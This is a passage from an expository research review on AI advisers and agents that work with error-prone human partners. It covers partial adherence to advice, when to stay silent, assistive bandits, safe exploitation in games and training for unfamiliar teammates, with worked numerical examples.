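The adviser chooses the advice that gives the effective policy the highest return. As in the modified task above, this problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms can solve. In this MDP, the results of the recommended action have weight θ and those of the person's habit have weight 1 − θ. The best advice never needs to be random or depend on the history, even though the person's behaviour looks random to the adviser.

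Realistic values of θ can be low. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71 per cent of the time, and a World Health Organization finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50 per cent. The model allows θ to vary with the state and the recommendation, since a doctor may accept a small change of dose more readily than a large one. If the person will instead adopt the advice in at most k states, finding which states would give the worst result is computationally hard, even for one given set of recommendations.

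A person who becomes more compliant can do worse if the advice stays fixed, as the junction user does when α rises from 0 to ¼. But if the adviser adjusts the advice, the best achievable return never falls when θ rises, because the adviser can recreate the old behaviour by sometimes recommending the habit.

As θ changes, the best advice stays constant over a range of values, then jumps to a different policy, because the task has finitely many deterministic policies and the difference in return between any two of them is a ratio of polynomials in θ, which changes sign only finitely many times. For θ close enough to 1, the ideal advice (the policy that would be optimal with perfect adherence) remains the best advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also write that recommending the habit itself is optimal for θ close enough to 0. This is true of the junctions but not in general, because in a one-step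 task, recommending the best action beats recommending a bad habit at every θ above 0.

"Close enough" can mean very different things. In one of the paper's simulations, a machine wears out in stages, and the ideal policy is to wait through the first four and repair from the fifth. In another, a patient in one of five states of health takes a low, medium or high dose of a drug. While the patient lives, each period earns 20 for a low dose, 15 for a medium dose and 10 for a high dose, so lower doses are better if they are safe. The ideal policy gives low doses in the two healthiest states and high doses in the other three.

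| Person's habit | Ideal advice remains best if θ is at least | Largest loss from always giving ideal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never repairs the machine | 0.88 | 13.34% |
| Always takes a low dose | 0.82 | 6.52% |
| Always takes a medium dose | 0.51 | 0.97% |
| Always takes a high dose | 0.20 | About 0% |

The losses are relative to the best advice at the same θ. What patients do when they ignore advice matters as much as the adherence level. A patient who ignores half the advice needs different advice if they take low doses when ignoring it, but not if they take high ones. This is probably because an unnecessary high dose lowers the reward for one period, whereas a low dose at the wrong time makes death more likely and so puts all later rewards at risk.

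### How much ignoring deviations can cost

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any size of loss, there is a task in which the ideal advice leaves the person worse off than no advice by at least that much. In a slightly simplified version of their construction, a doctor chooses between a familiar treatment and a new one, which gives an immediate bonus of 0.1. Either treatment then needs a follow-up decision, which leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1 in every later period or a bad state that gives nothing. The doctor always gets the follow-up to the familiar treatment right, and gets the follow-up to the new one wrong unless they take advice.

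The ideal advice is to use the new treatment and then choose the correct follow-up. Suppose the doctor follows each piece of advice nine times in ten. The discount factor λ multiplies a reward's weight once for each period of delay, so a λ close to 1 gives distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones.

| λ | Habit alone | Ideal advice, always followed | Ideal advice, followed 90% of the time |
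|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.10 | 8.19 | 7.45 |
| 0.99 | 98.01 | 98.11 | 89.28 |
| 0.999 | 998.00 | 998.10 | 908.27 |

The new treatment can add at most 0.1, but a missed follow-up loses everything afterwards. As λ approaches 1, the loss grows without limit. With λ at 0.9, the adviser should recommend the new treatment only if the doctor follows more than 98.9 per cent of the advice. Otherwise it should recommend the familiar one to keep the doctor away from the follow-up they get wrong.

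In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's own version, the advice also gives the wrong follow-up for the familiar treatment. This does no harm under perfect adherence, because the doctor never needs it, but it roughly doubles the loss when adherence is partial. The theorem holds without that flaw, but only if the loss is measured in absolute terms. As a share of the habit's payoff, the loss in the simplified version approaches θ(1 − θ), which is 9 per cent here and can't exceed 25 per cent. A bad state with a negative payoff would make the share larger.

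Deviations can also help, but only if the advice is not optimal for the task. Suppose the bad state gives a reward of 2 per period instead of 0, which makes it the better state. The doctor's habit alone never reaches it, because the habit leads there only after the new treatment, which the doctor never chooses unprompted. The original advice alone never reaches it either, because the advice leads there only after the familiar treatment, which it never recommends. With λ at 0.9, the habit earns 8.10 and perfect adherence earns 8.19, but a doctor who follows half the advice earns about 12.2, because the mixture often reaches the better state. The best possible plan earns 16.29.

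### When partial adherence leaves the best advice alone

Suppose the user at the junctions decides once, at the start, whether to trust the assistant. With probability α they follow every suggestion, and otherwise they act by habit throughout. Suggesting right twice then earns an average of α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0.5, which is never below 0.5. When α is ¼, the average is 0.625, compared with 0.4375 when the user decides afresh at each junction. The user is equally likely to accept each suggestion in both cases, but now never follows the first and then ignores the second.

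Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that this holds in any MDP. If the person adopts the whole policy with probability θ and otherwise keeps to their habit, the expected return is θR(advice) + (1 − θ)R(habit), where R is the return from following a policy throughout. The advice doesn't affect the second term, so the ideal advice is best whatever θ is. The person in effect makes a single decision, to follow the advice or ignore it, for the whole task. An adviser who can persuade a person to accept or reject a plan as a whole therefore doesn't need to know how likely they are to accept it.

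The best advice also stays the same if actions affect the immediate reward but not the next state, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients. Partial adherence lowers the total reward, but each case is a separate decision of the kind described at the start, so each patient's ideal treatment is still the right recommendation.

If the habit would earn the optimal value from a given state onwards, the adviser can recommend the habit in that state at any adherence level. It is not enough for the habit to choose the right action in that state alone. Suppose the junction user habitually goes right at the first junction, as the ideal plan requires, but still chooses at random at the second. If α is below ½, the assistant should suggest left at the first junction. When α is ¼, this raises the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.3125.

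### Acting beside a partner who makes mistakes

An agent that acts beside a person, instead of only advising them, can change the situations the person will face. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) calls one version of this the helper-AI problem. The agent and the person want the same thing but disagree about how likely each action is to lead to each result, and the agent is right. The agent commits to a policy first and the person responds to it, so the agent can choose a policy that steers the person's response. A NIPS reviewer of the paper describes a self-driving car whose human driver can take control at any time.

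For example, suppose a driver chooses between a main road, worth 6, and a shortcut, worth 10 if it is clear and nothing if it is blocked. The driver thinks the shortcut is clear 90 per cent of the time, but the car has the correct figure, 30 per cent. The driver expects 9 from the shortcut and takes it, earning 3 on average. If the car commits to driving slowly on the shortcut, so that a clear run is worth only 6, the driver expects 5.4 from it and takes the main road instead. By making the shortcut worse, the car raises the team's average payoff from 3 to 6. The slow driving does not reduce this payoff, because the driver never takes the shortcut.

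The method requires the agent's actions to affect what happens next. Dimitrakakis and colleagues measure an agent's influence by how much a change in its action can alter the probabilities of the next state. The measure runs from 0, when the agent's action has no effect on the next state, to 2, when the agent can replace one set of possible next states with an entirely different one. They use influence to bound how much performance the team can lose when the two players' beliefs differ. *Multi-view Sequential Games*, a related preprint by Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017), reports experiments in which a helper was useful even when its beliefs about the human were inaccurate.

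If the driver takes the shortcut anyway, perhaps after missing a turn, the car's commitment to drive slowly earns 1.8 on average, whereas driving normally would earn 3. So the best commitment from the start of the journey isn't the best one from the shortcut. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) proves that this conflict can arise even when the partner has accurate beliefs, if the partner chooses better options more often than worse ones but not always.

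Their counterexample needs only one choice by each player. The partner either takes a large prize or moves to a side room, where the agent can collect a small prize for the team or leave it. Suppose the large prize is worth 3 and the small one is worth 1, and the partner chooses each option with a probability proportional to its value. If the agent commits to collecting the small prize, the partner takes the large one three times in four, and the team averages 2.5. If the agent commits to leaving the small prize, the side room is worth nothing, so the partner never goes there and the team gets 3.

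| Agent's commitment | Team's payoff from the start | Team's payoff from the side room |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the small prize | 2.5 | 1 |
| Leave the small prize | 3 | 0 |

Neither commitment is best from both places. Kleine Büning and colleagues call a commitment dominating if no other does better from any state. They prove that a dominating commitment may not exist when the partner chooses actions with probabilities proportional to any strictly increasing function of the actions' values. This includes the Boltzmann-rational model, a standard description of imperfect human choice, which uses an exponential function. With the simplest exponential, the same prizes give 2.76 if the agent collects and 2.86 if it doesn't.

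Dynamic programming settles the later states first, so it would choose to collect the small prize in the side room and miss the better policy of committing to leave it. The adherence-aware MDP avoids this difficulty because the person's habit and adherence level stay the same whatever the agent recommends. In this example, the partner's mistakes depend on the agent's policy, so the agent can gain by making a mistake less tempting. This requires the partner to believe the commitment. Once the partner is in the side room, the agent would do better to collect the prize, and a partner who expects this will go there a quarter of the time.

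The difficulty arises with partners whose competence lies between optimal and random. A partner who always responds optimally would take the large prize whatever the agent does in the side room, and in general the agent can commit to its part of the joint optimum when it has such a partner. The agent cannot influence the choices of a partner who chooses uniformly at random, so a dominating commitment exists in that case too.

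A partner who usually picks the best action but occasionally acts at random can also leave the agent without a dominating commitment. Suppose the partner takes the wrong one of two actions 10 per cent of the time but plans as though they never make mistakes. A solo job gives the team a reward of 1. A joint job gives 2 if the partner does it right and −17 if they do it wrong, so its expected reward is 0.1. If the agent commits to helping with the joint job, the partner usually chooses it and the team averages 0.19. If the agent refuses to help, the joint job gives 0, so the partner usually chooses the solo job and the team averages 0.9. But once the partner has started the joint job, the agent should help, because an expected reward of 0.1 is better than 0.

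Kleine Büning and colleagues propose approximate methods that keep two sets of values, one for what is likely to happen and one for what the partner expects. They tested the methods in randomly generated tasks and in a maze where the agent unlocks doors and the partner moves a cart. With erratic partners, the methods consistently earned more than playing the agent's part of the joint optimum, and with nearly optimal partners they earned about the same. The methods are designed as though a dominating commitment exists, so they can still miss the best commitment.

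### When it is best to say nothing

If the adherence level is fixed, an adviser never needs to stay silent, because recommending what the person was about to do has the same effect. Silence becomes valuable when each piece of advice affects whether the person follows the next. Suppose a user follows advice with probability 0.8, but each suggestion halves that probability. The assistant could correct a mistake worth 1 now and another worth 4 later. Speaking up both times gains 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.4 on average, whereas waiting for the bigger mistake gains 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The assistant should speak now only if the present gain exceeds the later gain times the proportional drop in the user's chance of following advice, which here is a half. When Dieckow and Murena made acceptance decay exponentially and let their assistant stay silent, it saved its suggestions for critical states.

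In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model why the decay happens. A person makes a series of decisions. Unaided, they are always right in familiar situations and right 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar ones. The AI's advice is always correct, and the person follows it with a probability that Steyvers and Mayer call engagement. If the person would have been right anyway, advice reduces engagement by 30 per cent. If the advice prevents a mistake, or the person makes one after ignoring it, engagement moves 30 per cent of the way towards 1. The AI sees the situation and the result of each decision, but has to infer the person's engagement.

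Ten unnecessary pieces of advice in a row reduce the person's engagement from 1 to about 0.03. If they then enter an unfamiliar situation, their chance of making the right decision with the AI's help is 32 per cent, barely better than without it. If the AI had kept quiet those ten times, they would have followed its advice in the unfamiliar situation and been right.

Steyvers and Mayer calculated an approximately optimal policy by searching ahead over possible actions and their results. Under their default settings, the policy gave advice about half the time. In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, people were right 91 per cent of the time with this policy, 85 per cent with constant advice and 77 per cent with none. Across the main simulations, they were right 86.6 per cent of the time with the policy, 83.6 per cent with constant advice and 65.1 per cent with none. Constant advice therefore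 raised accuracy by 18.5 percentage points in the main simulations, and choosing when to advise raised it by another 3.

The advantage of selective advice depends on how well people manage alone. When they are right 90 per cent of the time in familiar situations, selective advice still beats constant advice, by 82.5 to 80.6 per cent. When they are right 80 per cent of the time or less, the optimal policy is to advise every time, because people make too many mistakes without advice. Staying silent is more valuable when engagement changes slowly. If each event moves engagement by 10 per cent instead of 30, the advantage of selective advice doubles to about 6 points.

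People who are worse at unfamiliar tasks can end up more accurate overall when they receive selective advice. Those who would always be wrong in unfamiliar situations on their own are right 92.8 per cent of the time overall, compared with 86.6 per cent for those who would be right in 30 per cent of those situations on their own. In the model, advice reduces engagement only when the person didn't need it. People who always need help in unfamiliar situations never receive unnecessary advice there, so they keep listening.

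These results come from simulations, and Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested the model's assumptions on people. One assumption is that people can tell whether they would have been right without the advice. A driver parking in their own garage probably can, but an investor who takes advice and makes money may not know what they would have done without it, and so may not notice that the advice was unnecessary.

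## When the agent misjudges its partner

An adviser can fully correct for a doctor's exaggeration only if it knows how much the doctor adds. Suppose the true severity is T, the adviser reports T − c, and the doctor adds b to the report. The doctor then treats for severity T − c + b, so the team loses (b − c)², compared with b² if the adviser reports honestly. Correcting therefore beats honesty only if c has the same sign as b and is less than twice as large. If the doctor adds 2, subtracting 1 or 3 cuts the loss from 4 to 1, but subtracting 5 raises it to 9. Adding 1 also raises the loss to 9, and an adviser might do this if it wrongly thought the doctor understated severity.

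If the adviser is unsure of b, it should subtract the mean, just as it would if b varied from case to case, and the average loss is again the variance. Suppose half of a hospital's doctors add nothing and half add 4, and the adviser doesn't know who is on duty. Reporting honestly gives a loss of 0 or 16, which averages 8, while subtracting 2 gives a loss of 4 every time. If instead half the doctors add 2 and half subtract 2, the mean is zero, so the adviser should report honestly even though it is certain the doctor will make a mistake.

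An adviser with only a rough estimate of a doctor's bias should correct for only part of it. Suppose doctors' biases average zero with a variance of 4, and the error in the adviser's estimate of this doctor's bias also has a variance of 4. The mean squared error is 4 whether the adviser ignores the estimate or subtracts all of it, but falls to 2 if the adviser subtracts half. As the adviser sees more cases, its estimate improves and it can subtract a larger share.

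The agent can use the average here because the loss is a squared error, but the average can mislead it at the flood wall. There, each unit the agent builds subtracts 0.5 from its payoff and adds 1 if the partner's half is at least that high. If the partner builds to 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise builds nothing, the partner's average height is 6. Building to 6 gives the agent an expected payoff of 0.6, but building to 10 gives it 1, because every unit is more likely than not to be useful. If the probability falls to 0.4, the agent should build nothing.

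### Helping someone who is still learning what they like

People's choices are a poor guide to their preferences while they are still learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps such a person, for instance by arranging their desk. In each round, the person suggests an arm of a bandit, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward it gave. The robot sees the suggestions but not the rewards.

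Suppose the person already knows which arm is best and sometimes suggests a different one, but still suggests the best arm more often than any other. The robot can then simply pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected total loss below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. In an ordinary bandit, where the player has to learn from rewards, the loss must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

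A robot can also help a learner under the fairly weak condition that the learner suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm. The robot keeps pulling every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm the learner has suggested most. The occasional pulls give the learner enough experience to recognise the best arm, and following the most common suggestion filters out the learner's mistakes. The team's average loss per round then falls to zero.

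If the robot wrongly assumes that the person already knows the best arm, the loss per round may never fall to zero. Suppose a familiar arm always pays 0.5 and a new one pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The person tries the new arm first and always suggests the arm with the better record. With probability 0.2, the first try fails and the person switches to the familiar arm. A robot that follows the most common suggestion, and the latest one in a tie, switches too. Neither ever tries the new arm again, so the team loses 0.3 in every later round. Averaged over good and bad starts, the long-run loss is at least 0.06 a round. Chan and colleagues prove that this pairing has a positive long-run loss per round for some bandits.

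A person who chooses badly alone may still be easy for a robot to help. In a bandit problem, someone who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats an arm after a reward and switches after a failure, so they leave the best arm whenever it fails to give a reward. But when each reward is either 1 or 0, the robot can infer the last reward exactly from the person's next suggestion. It can then run the best bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. No robot can do well if the person's suggestions carry too little information. To pick the best of N arms, each equally likely to be the best, with an error probability of at most f, the robot needs at least (1 − f) log₂N − 1 bits about which arm is best. With 16 arms and a 10 per cent error rate, that is 2.6 bits.

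Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people playing a four-armed bandit for 50 rounds, with each arm giving a reward of 1 or 0. They trained a neural network to assist each type of person, then also paired it with the other types. The table shows how much the robot changed the total reward.

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes a mostly greedy learner | Robot assumes the person knows the best arm |
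|---|---|---|---|
| Best record so far, with occasional random choices (mostly greedy) | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours good or uncertain arms, with noise) | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index (nearly optimal alone) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

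When the robot assumed that the person already knew the best arm, it hurt the results of four of the five learners. Assuming the wrong kind of learner could also do harm, but a robot trained for the mostly greedy learner helped all four weaker learners. Chan and colleagues attribute the small losses with the Gittins learner to their approximate training method, since a robot that only copied the suggestions would have lost nothing. They did not test real people, and they say that finding out how people actually learn is an important next step.

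In another version, the robot must either pull an arm itself or let the person choose. The trained robot first tried the arms evenly so that the person could learn each arm's reward, then let the person choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm the person seemed to prefer. A robot trained to help someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage.

### Estimating a partner's reliability during the task

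When Dieckow and Murena gave their assistant a wrong figure for how often the user follows suggestions, its performance fell most when the figure was much too high. The repair example from the previous section shows why this can happen. An adviser who overestimates how often the owner follows advice recommends a repair only on Tuesday, which leaves no second chance before the breakdown. This can cost up to 1.53 more than the best advice. An adviser who underestimates it recommends the more expensive Monday repair to someone who would have done it on Tuesday anyway, which costs at most 1 more.

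In the example with two junctions, underestimating adherence can instead be the worse error. Overestimating it reduces the reward by at most 0.06 compared with the best advice, while underestimating it can reduce the reward by 0.5, because the assistant steers a fully compliant user away from the reward of 1. But only overestimating adherence leaves the user worse off than they would be alone, so a designer whose first aim is to do no harm might still prefer to underestimate it.

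An assistant that underestimates the user's adherence may also never discover its error. If it suggests left at the first junction, a user who habitually goes left will do so whether or not they are listening. If it suggests right, a user with an adherence of ¾ complies three times as often as one with ¼, so each response is evidence of the user's adherence. Dieckow and Murena's assistant for unknown users keeps a range of hypotheses about the user's habits and adherence, reweights them after each action, and draws its suggestions from the policies that would suit those hypotheses. It therefore sometimes makes suggestions meant for a more compliant user. When adherence was 0.3 or lower in a grid with areas that strongly repelled the user, it performed as well as an assistant that knew the user's parameters.

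*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) instead estimates a co-player's general competence. Its system, Albatross, describes each co-player by one number, τ, and assumes that they choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(τ × value). At τ = 0 every action is equally likely. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, a player picks it 73 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at τ = 3. Albatross trains one network to predict how players at each τ behave and a second to respond to them. During a game it picks the τ that makes the co-player's moves so far most likely, and this estimate settles within 20 to 30 steps.

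When a finished soup is waiting near its partner in *Overcooked*, Albatross uses its estimate of the partner's rationality, τ, to decide who should serve it. If the estimate is high, Albatross leaves the soup to the partner and fetches an onion for the next one. If the estimate is low, it compensates by getting a dish and serving the soup itself. With a partner trained to imitate people, Albatross scored 37.6 per cent more on average than the previous best method, although it did not lead in the one kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone. Small errors in τ made little difference to the score, but greatly overestimating the partner reduced it substantially, much as Dieckow and Murena found for adherence.

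A single number can't represent the direction of a partner's errors. The doctor who always adds 2 is consistent, but an adviser that treated the excess as random error would have no reason to subtract it. Albatross still coped well with some systematically odd behavior. In five of six tests with scripted cooks, who would, for example, put onions or dishes all over the kitchen, it had a higher average score than a method trained on biased partners.

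The cause of a mistake can also determine what help is useful. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person who acts sensibly on a faulty memory, like someone who looks for a phone in odd places because they have forgotten where they last used it. Their simulated user sees an object, then must walk to the matching end of a maze. Their method needs fewer than 100 observed steps to estimate how quickly the user forgets. An assistant can then give a slightly forgetful user a reminder and tell a very forgetful one where to go. A model that treated the wrong turns as random would not distinguish these two users.

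### When both players are still learning

Sometimes an agent can't know what its partner will do because the partner is still learning. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader who moves first and a follower who responds, such as a user writing prompts for a chatbot. Each has their own goal and learns from their own noisy rewards. The usual standard for both is what they would earn if the follower always chose its best response and the leader planned for that. Donahue and colleagues prove that two learners can't always approach this standard.

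Their proof uses two nearly identical games. Each cell below gives the leader's average reward, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays b1 | Follower plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays a1** | 0.6, 0.01 | 0.2, and either 0 or 0.02 |
| **Leader plays a2** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If the uncertain reward is 0, the follower's best response to a1 is b1, so the leader should play a1 and earn 0.6. If it is 0.02, the follower's best response is b2, so the leader should play a2, which gives the follower 0.6. When the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, a few thousand rounds are too few to tell these two games apart reliably, so the players must behave much the same in both. But a1 gives the follower less than 0.6 in the second game, and a2 gives the leader less than 0.6 in the first. The best compromise is to play a2 in about six rounds out of seven, which still leaves one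 player roughly 0.09 per round short in one of the games.

Donahue and colleagues therefore propose a tolerant benchmark. For each margin ε up to a set limit, they calculate what a player could secure if the other chose any action within ε of the best, then add ε as a penalty for larger margins. The benchmark is the lowest of these totals. It reduces the leader's target in the first game from 0.6 to 0.51 and the follower's in the second from 0.6 to 0.03. Both new targets are achievable, but the second is so low that a follower who meets it may still do poorly.

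Standard algorithms can fail to reach even these targets. Suppose a1 earns the leader 0.6 if the follower plays b1 and 0.2 otherwise, while a2 earns 0.5 if the follower plays b1 and 0.4 otherwise. The follower does best with b1 in either case, but starts by trying both actions equally often. During that time, a1 averages 0.4 and a2 averages 0.45. A leader that commits to an action based on these averages will choose a2 and earn 0.5 a round once the follower settles on b1, when a1 would have earned 0.6. In Donahue and colleagues' version, the follower also loses 0.1 a round.

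In their remedy, the leader discards its early results and judges its actions only once the follower has partly settled, which serves a similar purpose to lenient learning. Each player's total shortfall from the tolerant benchmark then grows no faster than about T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. At that rate, a game 1,000 times as long has about 100 times the total shortfall, or a tenth as much per round. No pair of algorithms can improve on that rate in general, but faster learning is possible if the players agree about which outcomes are meaningfully different.

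### Exploiting an opponent safely

In a purely competitive game, an agent's minimax strategy guarantees it the best worst-case result. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. *Student of Games* (2021) points out that a minimax strategy can win if the opponent makes mistakes, but in rock-paper-scissors it averages zero against any opponent, even one who always plays rock.

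Suppose the opponent plays rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each. Always playing paper wins 40 per cent of rounds and loses 30 per cent, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. An opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round, so the worst case is −1 per round. The agent also needs about 200 rounds before a 40 per cent rate of rock is two standard errors above the one-third expected from even play. An opponent could fake the bias during those rounds without losing anything on average, because the agent is still mixing evenly.

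McCracken and Bowling limit this danger in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* by restricting the agent to ε-safe strategies, which can fall at most ε below the value it can guarantee itself. From these, the agent picks the one that does best against its model of the opponent. Here it should keep playing rock a third of the time, but play paper more often and scissors less often.

| Rock, paper, scissors | Gain if the model is right | Worst case |
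|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3, 8/15, 2/15 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.067 | −0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | −1 |

The third strategy keeps two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. The best choice depends on how far the agent trusts its model. If the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays the most damaging reply, the even mixture is best until p reaches 5/6, the third strategy is best from there to 20/21, and always playing paper is best above that. Game theorists call the result of this calculation a restricted Nash response. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) cites earlier findings that, for some values of p, such a response makes the agent much less exploitable while giving up only a little of the gain.

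All the strategies in the table except the first put something at risk. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) show when an agent can depart from the minimax strategy and still guarantee at least the value of the game over a whole match. The opponent must first give the agent a "gift", a mistake that earns the agent more than the game's value even while it plays safely. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against the even mixture. But if the opponent could also forfeit a round, giving the agent 1 point, the agent could respond to one forfeit by playing paper for a round. It would risk 1 point, and its expected total still couldn't fall below zero.

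Winnings that come from luck don't count as gifts from the opponent. Suppose the agent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability in the first round and, if it wins, risks its winnings by playing paper in the next. The first round averages zero. The agent wins it a third of the time, and an opponent who expects paper then takes 1 back, so the agent's expected total is −1/3. To be safe, the agent must count only what the opponent's mistakes were worth on average, not its own good luck.

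An agent that accepts a small loss over the whole match can exploit more of its opponent's mistakes. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) tests an algorithm that risks essentially none of the minimax strategy's winnings. The algorithm won steadily against an opponent who played the minimax strategy but chose at random in 5 per cent of rounds, while a standard learning algorithm lost money. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a fixed safety budget to every strategy the agent uses, including moves made only to learn about the opponent. A wrong model of the opponent can then reduce the agent's gain but can't push its worst-case average below the chosen floor.

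In large games such as no-limit poker, nobody knows the exact minimax strategy, so a program can't guarantee the game's value. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, instead use the worst-case payoff of the program's own approximate strategy as the guaranteed minimum.

Wu, Tang and colleagues, in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, apply worst-case reasoning to an agent that has only recordings of its co-player. Training against an imitation of the co-player can fail because the imitation may behave quite differently from the original in situations the recordings don't cover. In a football simulator, agents trained this way soon beat the imitation but did much worse against the real opponent. Wu and colleagues instead have the agent plan for the worst co-player that fits the recordings. Suppose a recorded line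 of play earns 4. The agent can safely switch to an unrecorded line that earns at least 5 whatever the co-player does, but it should stay with the recorded one if the alternative could earn anything from 2 to 10.

### Preparing for unfamiliar partners

A worst-case guarantee is less useful in a team, because a partner who can do anything can usually make the team fail whatever the agent does. The agent has to decide which partners are plausible and what to protect itself against. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) considers both maximizing the lowest payoff across plausible partners and minimizing the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's payoff and the best it could have received with that partner.

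The two can recommend different actions. In Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein's matrix, suppose the teammate might always play b0, b1 or b2.

| Agent's action | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0 | 40 |
| a1 | 10 | 30 |
| a2 | 0 | 25 |

An agent that wants the highest guaranteed payoff picks a1, and one that wants to keep its largest possible regret low picks a2. If the second agent can randomise, it can cut its largest expected regret to 15.4 by playing a0 with probability 5/13 and a2 otherwise. Randomising never helps against a known partner, but it can help an agent that doesn't know its partner and is guarding against the worst case.

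Such guarantees cover only the partners the agent prepared for. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* shows that if real partners differ from the training partners by at most ε on the paper's measure, the guaranteed payoff falls by no more than εT²r/2, where T is the number of steps and r is the largest reward per step. With 20 steps, rewards of up to 1 and an ε of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, so it is 100 times as large for a task ten times as long.

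To prepare the agent for more kinds of partners, a designer can train new ones that expose its weaknesses. But simply rewarding these partners when the team does badly teaches them to sabotage it. Suppose the agent chooses A or B and the partner chooses C, D or E. The team earns 1 for A with C or B with D, 0 for A with D or B with C, and −1 whenever the partner chooses E. A partner trained to lower the score always chooses E. A and B then score the same, so the agent learns nothing from training with this partner.

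Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, allow the adversary only policies that would be a best response to some possible partner, which rules out E. If the agent always plays A, the adversary can still choose D, because D is the best response to B. So the agent learns to play A and B equally often, and averages 0.5 with either kind of partner. To enforce the rule in larger games, they train each adversary only to do well with a partner called a manipulator, and train the manipulator to steer what the adversary learns.

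In a small *Overcooked* kitchen, an earlier method that rewarded agents for working badly with outsiders produced agents that scored 240 with their training partners and 1.25 with others. The agents got the low score by standing in front of the plate dispenser, though it could be mistaken for a sign of incompatible cooking styles. With Lauffer and colleagues' restriction, the same method produced agents that scored 240 with both groups. The restriction also helped the researchers find a real weakness in an existing agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself. That agent played as if everyone would circle the kitchen clockwise, and the score fell to 4.6 when its partner sensibly went the other way.

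*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains partners to maximise the agent's regret plus a reward for competence. Let V be the partner's return with its ideal teammate and W its return with the agent. The partner maximises (V − W) + λV. The most competent partner possible has V = R_max and W no higher than R_max, so it scores at least λR_max. The partner that maximises this objective must score at least as much, and its W is no lower than the minimum return, R_min. Its V is therefore at least (λR_max + R_min)/(1 + λ). If R_max is 100 and R_min is 0, a λ of 1 guarantees a competence of at least 50, and a λ of 4 guarantees at least 80.

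A partner can pass this test and still be a saboteur. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well but shuts down for good if anyone comes too close. The chef's V is high because its ideal teammate keeps its distance, but an agent that gets too close once can no longer finish a dish. ROTATE therefore rewards competence from every situation that arises in training, including those caused by the agent's own errors. In a five-step test game with a sabotage move, partners trained only on regret measured from the start of the game would almost certainly sabotage in over a third of situations, whereas ROTATE's partners almost never would.

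Agents trained with ROTATE had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in five of six tasks. In the sixth, a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone, the best agent had trained with partners that tried to lower the score. This training taught the agent not to rely on its partner, which helped in that kitchen but gave the worst results in two tasks that depend on cooperation. Training with the most helpful partners wasn't always best. In one kitchen an intermediate weight on partner competence worked best, while in a foraging game a higher weight was better.

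Training cannot remove all regret if the agent has to act before it learns anything about its partner. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two agents each fetch one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible partner always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. An agent that picks at random fails half the time with each partner, and any other policy fails more than half the time with one of them.

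## What experiments with learning agents and people show

To test whether an agent compensates for a partner's mistake, an experimenter needs a partner that errs in a known direction and a way to tell whether the agent's behaviour moves against the error, moves with it or stays the same. Few experiments have both. Many show only that an agent behaves differently with different partners, which could be due to compensating for the error, following it or a simple difference in habits.

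### Two learners and a hidden number

Swaminathan simulated a game between two Q-learners. Agent A has a hidden number and signals agent B with a number that may or may not match it. B sees only the signal and answers with a number. Both gain a point if the hidden number and B's answer add up to 10, and lose a point otherwise. In the control condition, both agents learn throughout. In the other condition, B learns only from A's revealed choices during the first fifth of the rounds, then stops learning. This is meant to imitate anchoring, the human tendency to rely too heavily on early information.

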